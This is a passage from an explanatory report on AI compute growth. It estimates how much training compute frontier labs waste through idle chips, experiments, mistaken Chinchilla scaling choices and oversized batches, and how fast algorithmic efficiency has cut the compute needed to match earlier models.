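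An earlier analysis by Epoch AI went back to 2021 and split the record at April 2024 instead. It found about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after.

Epoch AI's work on the length of training runs assumed that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year (1.6 doublings). If it did so throughout, while compute grew fivefold a year (2.3 doublings), then b was about 1.5 points per doubling for non-reasoning models and 3.6 for reasoning models. Returns therefore appear to have more than doubled.

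A more likely explanation is that the formula leaves out something that grew. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that several changes came within a few months of one another. Developers used more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, and models began to use far more compute when answering. Ord's *How well does RL scale?* (2025) argues that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models think for longer, and that it improves answers of a fixed length much less. If so, a good part of the 14 points a year comes from compute used after training, which the usual training figures exclude.

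The speedup may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI tested four measures and found an acceleration in three: the index itself, a collection of mathematics tests, and the research organization METR's measure of the length of task that models can complete. All three lean toward mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because software can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

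The points are also not a natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares them to IQ points. A gain from 125 to 135 need not be the same amount of improvement as a gain from 150 to 160. And because AI developers and benchmark designers respond to each other, a shared flaw in the tests could produce an apparent speedup in several measures at once. These problems weaken the claim that the pace of progress more than doubled, but it is much harder to argue that a gain of 14 points a year is really a slowdown.

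So progress has not slowed as expected, at least since 2023 and in the fields that the index covers best. Nobody has a comparable index for 2012 to 2018, so we can't tell whether progress slowed when compute growth did. Garfinkel had also made the forecast conditional on no major change to the status quo, and reasoning models were arguably such a change. Later results don't refute the claim that people had overestimated the return on compute before 2018, because they don't change what the earlier compute achieved.

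The argument's warning about what happens when compute growth slows remains untested. If frontier training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, and everything else stayed the same, the formula would give about 10 points a year instead of 14. Progress would be markedly slower, but still faster than before reasoning models. The slowdown would be larger if algorithmic progress also depends on growing compute.

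## How much training compute is wasted?

Developers waste a good deal of computing power, but published figures for training compute leave out much of that waste. The waste they do include has not risen nearly fast enough to explain the growth in the figures.

| Kind of waste | Does a 6ND count include it? |
|---|---|
| Idle or stalled chips | No, but it can distort estimates based on chip time |
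| Experiments and abandoned runs | No |
| Wrong balance of model size and data | Yes |
| Very large batches | Yes |

A steady rate of waste, however high, has no effect on growth. This is easiest to see if we write training compute as a product:

training compute = compute needed × excess factor

A training run's excess factor is the compute it used divided by what a careful developer would have used to get the same result with the methods and data of the time. If every frontier run uses twice as much as a careful developer would, the excess factor stays at 2, and compute grows as fast as it would without waste. Waste alone could produce fivefold annual growth only if the excess factor also rose fivefold every year. After six years, the factor would be more than 15,000 times its starting value, and a careful developer could match a frontier run with less than a ten-thousandth of its compute.

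### Idle and stalled chips

No training run gets close to its chips' peak speed. Chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and a hardware failure can stop a whole run. The technology news site The Information reported in 2026 that xAI, which has around 500,000 Nvidia chips, had recently averaged about 11% utilization, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company told the site that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to exceed 40%, and called 11% "appallingly low". The same amount of computation takes 3.6 times as many chip-hours at 11% utilization as at 40%.

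The 11% may not describe a typical pre-training run, though. According to the article, training is "bursty", meaning that researchers use many chips at once, then use them less while studying the results. An average over several weeks would include those slower periods.

Reinforcement learning also lowers the figure. The model has to write out its answers before software can score them, and it writes one token at a time, which leaves the chips' arithmetic circuits waiting for memory. xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. When Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, needed utilization figures for an Epoch AI analysis, they assumed 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. (Their appendix gives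 a still lower range for reinforcement learning, 1–10%.)

This probably explains only part of xAI's result. Suppose pre-training runs at 40% and reinforcement learning at 10%. A company that splits its chip time equally between them will average 25%, even if no one has been careless. To average 11%, it would have to devote 97% of its chip time to reinforcement learning.

xAI isn't the only company with this problem. Nvidia reviewed a group of its own large clusters and found that training utilization averaged about 20% over two weeks, against the 35–50% it considers healthy, as Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe. Only about a fifth of the work on those clusters reported its utilization at all, and some of the reports were wrong. One job on 288 chips reported 54%, but counters built into the chips showed 26%, because the training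 software had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design. The counters record how often the tensor cores are busy and how fast the chip is running, so they don't depend on anyone's formula for the model.

Low utilization can distort compute estimates based on chip time, but not counts made with 6ND. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days. At 40% utilization, the chips perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but at 11% they perform 8.5 × 10²⁵. An analyst who assumed 40% when the actual figure was 11% would overestimate the compute by a factor of 3.6.

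If utilization had been falling for years without analysts noticing, the recorded growth would be too high. But even if every frontier developer's utilization had fallen from 40% in 2020 to 11% in 2026, and analysts had estimated all their compute from chip time, true growth would still have been 4.0-fold a year instead of the recorded fivefold. Among the few models with published figures, utilization has been flat or has risen slightly.

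Leaving chips idle now also clearly means giving up rental income. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX, which has taken over xAI, makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. Elon Musk has warned the company's engineers that "wasting GPUs" is a firing offense.

### Experiments and abandoned runs

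Most of the computing power that AI companies buy for research and development doesn't go into the models they release. Denain and Wu estimated the share that went into released models at three companies.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

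MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, then converted the training compute of those models into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For example, a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China with the same peak speed, needs 3.4 million chip-hours at 25% utilization. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $6.7 million. The cost rises to $11.2 million at 15% utilization and falls to $4.8 million at 35%. Denain and Wu therefore repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilization and price.

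These shares are rough estimates. Much of MiniMax's total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the company's R&D total still includes the work on them. Z.ai's disclosed spending leaves out hardware it owns, so its true share is probably lower than 12.3%.

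These are also shares of spending. Final runs make up a larger share of the FLOP, because chips do less arithmetic per hour in experiments, which involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If final runs take 10% of the spending and everything else runs at half their utilization, final runs account for 18% of the FLOP.

The other 80–90% includes synthetic data, basic research and small tests of ideas that might otherwise have failed in an expensive final run, so it would be wrong to call it all waste. A test that rules out a bad idea is useful even though no released model uses that idea. Some of the money surely went on bugs and badly planned runs, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

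We can check how much exploration is necessary by looking at companies that can copy the leaders. They should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of their spending. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign, fits this pattern. But Z.ai's split between experiments and final runs looks much like OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

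None of this work adds to published training compute, however much of it is wasted. If anything, a developer with a fixed budget who spends more on experiments has less left for the final run.

### The wrong balance of size and data

A developer can spend a given amount of compute training a large model on little data or a smaller model on more data. The wrong choice wastes compute that is included in 6ND, and the leading developers made that choice for about two years.

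Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that most of any extra compute should go into bigger models. Under their rule, the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73, so ten times the compute calls for about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Several later, larger models used about as many tokens.

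Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues tested this advice at DeepMind in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, each roughly with the square root of compute. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb.

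Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' error to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on a single schedule that was far too long for most of their runs, which made short runs look worse than they should have.

Later work found this was a minor factor. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the older result and then changed one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The table shows how the exponent for model size changed on one of their two datasets.

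| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

(The reproduction should be compared with 0.88, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found before they adjusted for batch size.)

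The warmup is a period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. The smallest models should have trained on fewer tokens than that in total, so they had to see more data than they needed just to finish the warmup. This made the best amount of data seem to grow more slowly with compute than it does, and the best model size seem to grow faster.

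*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which are a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a small one. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, left out the same parameters and simulated models in the older study's size range. They got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73. The two explanations overlap, since both involve the uncounted parameters, but they differ on how much the warmup and tuning mattered. Under both, the learning-rate schedule was not the main cause.

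### How much did GPT-3 waste?

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that lets us estimate the cost of the error:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The fitted values before rounding were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849.

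For GPT-3, the size term comes to 0.062 and the data term to 0.221, so the model was mainly short of data. The total above the floor is 0.283. The cheapest way to reach the same total is the point where 1% more parameters would help exactly as much as 1% more data, since each adds 1% to the compute. This happens when

α × size term = β × data term

The size term should then be 0.129 and the data term 0.154. Solving for N and D gives a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 1.06 trillion tokens. Training this model would take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 3.15 × 10²³ for GPT-3, so training GPT-3 took 2.4 times as much compute as necessary.

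However, this answer is sensitive to the fitted values. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β to 0.28, which was enough to distort the formula's predictions. They have confirmed that their fitting software also stopped too early. Confidence intervals as narrow as theirs would have required about 600,000 experiments.

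| Version of the formula | Best size | Best number of tokens | GPT-3's excess factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 15 billion | 1.18 trillion | 3.0 |
| Original, unrounded | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 2.4 |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.6 |

The refitted formula is the most believable because it fits the data better and implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues used. Their original formula implies about 70 at Chinchilla's scale. So the common claim that GPT-3 wasted more than half its compute is probably too strong, and the real figure is nearer 40%. Even this estimate treats GPT-3's design and data as if they matched Chinchilla's.

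The next table applies the refitted formula to later models, with training compute calculated as 6ND. The two Llama models lie well outside the range of the original experiments, so their factors are less reliable.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Excess factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.6 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.0 |
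| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.9 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 |

Waste did rise from GPT-3 to Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, which used 2.7 times as much compute and had an excess factor 1.8 times as high. On a logarithmic scale, a worse balance between parameters and data accounts for more than half of the extra compute. Waste kept growing as models got bigger because developers added parameters without adding data. Gundlach and colleagues likewise treat the penalty for following the 2020 rule as changing with scale.

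Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year after developers began correcting this mistake in 2022, which suggests that the mistake was not the main reason for the growth. Llama 3 405B, whose excess factor was close to 1, took 44 times as much compute as Megatron-Turing NLG.

Whether to call the episode careless is partly subjective. The Chinchilla experiments could have been run with the technology available in 2020, so the waste was avoidable in principle. But the developers were following the best published advice, and nobody properly explained its mistakes until 2024.

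### Very large batches

Developers can also use extra compute to finish training sooner. Training software processes a batch of examples, averages the adjustments computed from them and updates the parameters once. Many chips can share the work on a large batch, but the updates must happen one after another. Larger batches therefore let a developer use more chips and make fewer updates.

At first this costs almost nothing. A small batch gives a noisy idea of the best direction in which to change the parameters, and a larger one improves it. Once the noise has mostly averaged out, though, doubling the batch barely improves the update and simply doubles the work. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with the formula

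(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of steps and E the number of examples needed to reach a given level of performance, and S_min and E_min are their smallest possible values. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min. Compute for a given model is proportional to the number of examples, so the formula gives the extra compute needed to train in fewer steps.

| Batch size relative to critical | Compute relative to minimum | Steps relative to minimum |
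|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.25 | 5 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| Four times | 5 | 1.25 |

Raising the batch size from a quarter of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of training steps by a factor of 2.5 and uses 1.6 times as much compute. Raising it again to four times the critical size cuts the number of steps by only a further factor of 1.6 and uses 2.5 times as much compute.

The critical batch size grows with the amount of training data, so runs on more data can use larger batches, and therefore bigger clusters, without wasting a larger share of their compute. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and recorded how many steps each needed at different batch sizes. They defined the critical size more strictly, as the point where training needs 20% more steps than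 it would if doubling the batch always halved the number of steps. It rose when they trained the same model on more data, but hardly changed when they enlarged the model and kept the data fixed.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula based on this work, in which the critical batch size is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens and D is the number of training tokens. The formula gives a critical batch size of about 6 million tokens for GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, and about 36 million for Llama 3 405B, which was trained on 15.6 trillion. These are long extrapolations from small models, and the critical batch size may not keep growing that far. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues restarted training from saved copies of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tried different batch sizes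 from each copy. The critical batch size began near zero, rose quickly and then leveled off at about 17 million tokens.

Merrill and colleagues also found that the usual shortcut, which estimates the critical batch size from the noise in the updates, underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Developers who relied on it may have used smaller batches than they could have, which makes training slower but doesn't use more compute. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model in 43% fewer steps, with slightly lower loss, by starting with a small batch size and doubling it twice.

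Newer work treats batch size as something to optimize. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a scaling law that splits the training data into steps and batch size, so that a developer can predict how much compute a batch that is too large would waste. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) still relies on direct measurements like those Merrill and colleagues made. Nobody has published a record of how far frontier runs exceed their critical batch size, so we can't rule out that this kind of waste has increased somewhat. But developers have little reason to go far beyond that size, since they would be paying for chips that hardly speed up training.

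### Training small models for longer

Some models look wasteful because their developers deliberately trained them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. It doesn't account for the cost of using the model afterwards.

Training takes about 6N FLOP per token and use takes about 2N, so the total over a model's lifetime is

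6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens in use)

A smaller model takes less compute to use. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) looks for the combination of model size and training data that minimizes the total compute for training and use at a given quality. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about twice as much data can match that quality. Training then takes 5.6 × 10²² FLOP instead of 4.8 × 10²², but use takes only 2.8 × 10²² instead of 5.2 × 10²², so the total falls by about a sixth. In a larger example, with 10 trillion tokens of use, the total falls by 28%, even though training compute rises by 29%.

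Training Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with 186 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by training on 3.3 trillion tokens, but it would have needed 2.7 times as much compute for each token it processed or generated. The smaller model saves enough compute in use to make up for its extra training after about 11 trillion tokens, or 30 billion a day for a year. That is a lot for one company, but anyone can download Llama, so many companies share the benefit. Smaller models also respond faster and fit on cheaper hardware.

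The number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models, which anyone can download, has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. By 2025, recent models were using about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3 at 400 tokens per active parameter and Kimi K2 at 484. Both are mixtures of experts, and their ratios drop to 22 and 16 if we count all their parameters instead of only the active ones. Hoffmann and colleagues studied models that use every parameter for every token, so it isn't clear which ratio to compare with the Chinchilla ratio.

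In the refitted formula, even a twentyfold departure from the best ratio of tokens to parameters raises the training compute needed for the same loss by a factor of only about 2.1. The true increase may be larger. Sardana and colleagues trained models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that they kept improving, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts.

### Has waste risen enough?

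None of these changes comes close to explaining the growth in training compute. We can estimate the most they could explain by choosing the assumptions that most favor the waste explanation.

Suppose the typical frontier model's excess factor rose from GPT-3's 1.6 to the 2.1 of a heavily overtrained model. That raises compute 1.3-fold, and we count the whole increase as waste. Suppose also that developers went from very small batches to the critical size that McCandlish and colleagues defined, which doubles compute. Finally, suppose utilization fell from 40% to 11% everywhere without analysts noticing, so the records overstate compute by a factor of 3.6. These factors multiply to about 9.5.

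Compute that grows fivefold a year for six years increases more than 15,000-fold. Dividing that increase by 9.5 would still leave growth of 3.4-fold a year. The three assumptions would account for less than a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and the evidence doesn't fully support any of them.

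## How much less compute does the same result take now?

The same result often takes many times less compute now. By 2019, matching AlexNet's 2012 accuracy took 1/44 of the original compute. Training a model as good as GPT-2 now takes perhaps 1/40 to 1/20 of the compute it took in 2019. For recent chatbots, some estimates are that the compute needed falls more than tenfold a year, but these are much less reliable.

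All three figures come from the fixed-target method. A researcher picks a level of performance, such as a test score, and tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it. If that minimum falls from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP in two years, it has fallen by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, per year. Unlike an excess factor, this method compares earlier models with later ones, so it counts new inventions as well as corrected mistakes.

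### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown took AlexNet's accuracy as their target. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, AlexNet's first five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of newer designs, mostly with public code, and counted the compute each needed to do as well:

compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × number of epochs

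An epoch is one pass through the training images. The table shows some of the models that held the record for least compute.

| Model | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in FLOP per epoch | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more compute per image than AlexNet but needed far fewer passes over the training images. Most of ShuffleNet's gain came from using less compute per image. The compute needed for the same result halved about every 16 months over seven years. Moore's law would have given an elevenfold improvement in hardware over that period.

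Some of the 44-fold gain depends on choices that have little to do with the quality of the algorithms. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the newer models' learning rate fell during training. This barely affected final accuracy, but it often made the models look two to four times as efficient, because they reached AlexNet's level sooner.

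The choice of target accuracy can matter even more. Ho, in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, reproduces an analysis by Erdil and Besiroglu in which the halving time differs by a factor of ten depending on the accuracy chosen. Hernandez and Brown had earlier found nearly the same halving time, 17 months, when they repeated their exercise with the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a later image classifier.

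### What it costs to reproduce GPT-2

The best-documented case for language models is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI trained the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices. These rented for $8 an hour each, so the run would have cost about $43,000. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on CORE, a measure that combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. He used nanochat, a small public program for training language models. The run took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost $73, at $24 an hour for the eight chips. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) credits the roughly 600-fold fall in cost to better hardware, software, algorithms and data.

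To see how much of the saving came from using less compute, we can split the cost into three factors:

cost = FLOP needed / (peak FLOP per dollar × utilization)

Nanochat's software recorded 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the new run. OpenAI never published a figure for GPT-2, so we have to estimate it. The training text was about 40 gigabytes, or 10.7 billion tokens, and 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for each pass through it. Sources disagree about the number of passes. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* assumes 10, which gives 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The prices and peak speeds of the chips determine the other two factors.

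| Factor | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 22× |
| Peak FLOP per dollar | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3× |
| Utilization | 12% | 50% | 4.2× |
| Cost | $43,000 | $73 | 590× |

On a logarithmic scale, the reduction in FLOP accounts for about half of the fall in cost, cheaper hardware for 29%, and better utilization for the rest. If OpenAI actually made 20 passes through the text, the reduction in FLOP doubles to 44-fold and the gain in utilization halves to 2.1-fold. In either case, the compute needed fell 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, close to the rate for AlexNet.

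*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) splits the drop in cost differently. It suggests a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for software optimizations, 5 for better learning algorithms and 8 for better data. This is a rough guess, but it fits the calculation above fairly well, since the last two factors multiply to 40.

Gundlach analyzed an earlier reproduction, which cost Karpathy $672 in 2024, and divided the fall in cost into factors of about 10 for hardware, 3 for fewer FLOP and 2.25 for everything else. However, the hardware factor uses a peak speed for the H100 that is twice its normal 16-bit speed. Using the normal speed lowers the hardware factor to about 5.5 and raises the factor for everything else to above 4.

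Part of the 22-fold gain since 2019 probably reflects waste in the original GPT-2 run rather than new inventions. Gundlach suggests that OpenAI might have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently just by collecting more text, repeating it less and choosing a better balance of model size and data, all of which researchers could have discovered in 2019.

The cost has kept falling. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how each new version beat the last:

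- 8-bit arithmetic cut the time from 3.04 to 2.91 hours in February 2026. Each training step was slightly less effective but took less time.
- Doubling the batch size brought it to 2.76 hours.
- Switching to ClimbMix, a text collection from Nvidia, brought it to 2.02 hours in March.
- A set of changes found by an automated research program brought it to 1.80 hours.

By June the record was 1.65 hours, according to *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (lzwjava, 2026). A run of that length costs about $40 at the same rental price, roughly a thousandth of the 2019 cost.

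Small improvements in these records may be luck. When Karpathy trained the ClimbMix model seven times with identical settings, its CORE score ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the seven runs scored below GPT-2's 0.2565.

### A race on fixed hardware

A related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, keeps the hardware fixed. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model with 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on a fixed collection of web text. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The record fell to 81.2 seconds in May (djdumpling, 2026) and to 77.34 seconds in June, according to a post listed on Backlist's *@ypwang61* page. That makes the latest version 35 times as fast as the first.

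Nearly all of this comes from needing fewer FLOP. Gundlach estimates that everything else, including better utilization and lower precision, contributed only a factor of about 1.1, partly because the starting code already used the chips well.

The contest's yearly rate of improvement overstates how fast the field was making discoveries. The gain was 31-fold in 22 months, or 6.5-fold a year, but the starting code used a design much like GPT-2's, and contestants could borrow five years of published research. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants imported directly, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and only 1.6 to ideas they invented. A better guide to the field's pace is 1.6-fold a year, which spreads the same gain over the seven years since GPT-2.

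The savings don't seem to be running out. In July, METR (2026) estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 of labor. The effort needed for each record had stayed roughly constant, though METR considers these figures very uncertain. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has acknowledged that some of the tricks may be useful only for small models.

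### GPT-3's compute, five years later

Another way to measure progress is to hold compute fixed and see how much performance improves. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Both models used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer one does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

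Ho estimated how much compute an older kind of model would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score, using the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. The estimate implies an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Over the five years between the models, that compounds to between about 40-fold and 4,000-fold, so the total saving is very uncertain.

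The AlexNet and GPT-2 studies measured how little compute new methods need to match an old result, while Ho's comparison estimates how much compute old methods would need to match a new one. Ho had pointed out in 2024 that people often confuse these two questions and that the answers could differ, especially over long periods.

OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token, whereas GPT-3 uses all 175 billion. If the two models used equal training compute, 6ND implies that gpt-oss-20b saw about 49 times as many tokens, or roughly 15 trillion. Using a smaller model and more data can't by itself explain a gain of 40-fold or more, because GPT-3's poor balance of the two raised its compute by a factor of only about 1.6. The rest must come from changes such as the mixture-of-experts design, better text and post-training, which for gpt-oss-20b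 included training in step-by-step reasoning.

### An estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year

Some estimates for recent models are far higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

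Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher set minimum scores five points apart and, for each one, selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that did. Scher then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those models' compute against their release dates to estimate how fast the compute needed for that score fell each year.

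| Minimum score | Models on the line | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |

The median slope across all the lines was 16-fold a year. The average, weighted toward the lines Scher trusted more, was 57-fold. Scher's overall estimate, which also drew on other research, was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

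The table shows the main weakness, which is that each line rests on a handful of models, so a single unusual one can change the slope enormously. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later, apparently with far less compute. xAI had probably used more compute than its competitors needed for the same result, since algorithms didn't improve that much in a week. Ho gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth as much compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall 5¹²-fold, or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

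Outliers like these only partly explain the high weighted average. When Scher left out both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model with unusually high compute, it fell only from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold.

Missing models are harder to correct for. OpenAI's o1 came out before Grok 3 and may have matched it with less compute, but there is no good estimate of o1's compute, so Scher couldn't include it. Starting the line at a model that used less compute would have made it less steep. The same problem affects the lowest scores. GPT-4 starts the lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20 points because the data contain no earlier, weaker models, though GPT-3.5 had probably already passed 5 points.

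Errors in the compute estimates can also inflate the rate. A model is more likely to set a record, and so to end up on a trend line, if Epoch AI has underestimated its compute. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year because a few estimates were wrong.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make a fast rate of decline more believable. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and scored higher. That is an 11-fold fall in compute, equivalent to 46-fold a year. Because the same company developed both models, the fall can't be explained by comparing an efficient developer with a wasteful one, but one pair of models can't establish a trend.

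*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used nearly the same method with a different index and found that the compute needed fell by a median of about tenfold a year, with individual estimates from twofold to 400-fold. Its researchers considered the method unreliable and put the result in an appendix. A yearly fall of around tenfold seems plausible for matching earlier benchmark scores since 2023, but the higher figures depend on a few lines fitted to very little data. Studies that fit one formula to many models mostly give lower rates, including a well-known estimate of threefold a year for pre-training.

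### The contribution of reasoning models

Reasoning models are one reason for the fast rate since 2023. Scher's data use each one's score at its highest level of effort, so recent models that think for a long time before answering are compared with older ones that answered at once. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems, early reasoning models did about as well as ordinary models would have done with ten times the training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists their conclusion that reasoning was as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

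The saving in training compute comes with greater use of compute when the model runs. In Scher's comparison of the two Qwen models, the newer one generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, roughly seven times the older one's 8.5 million.

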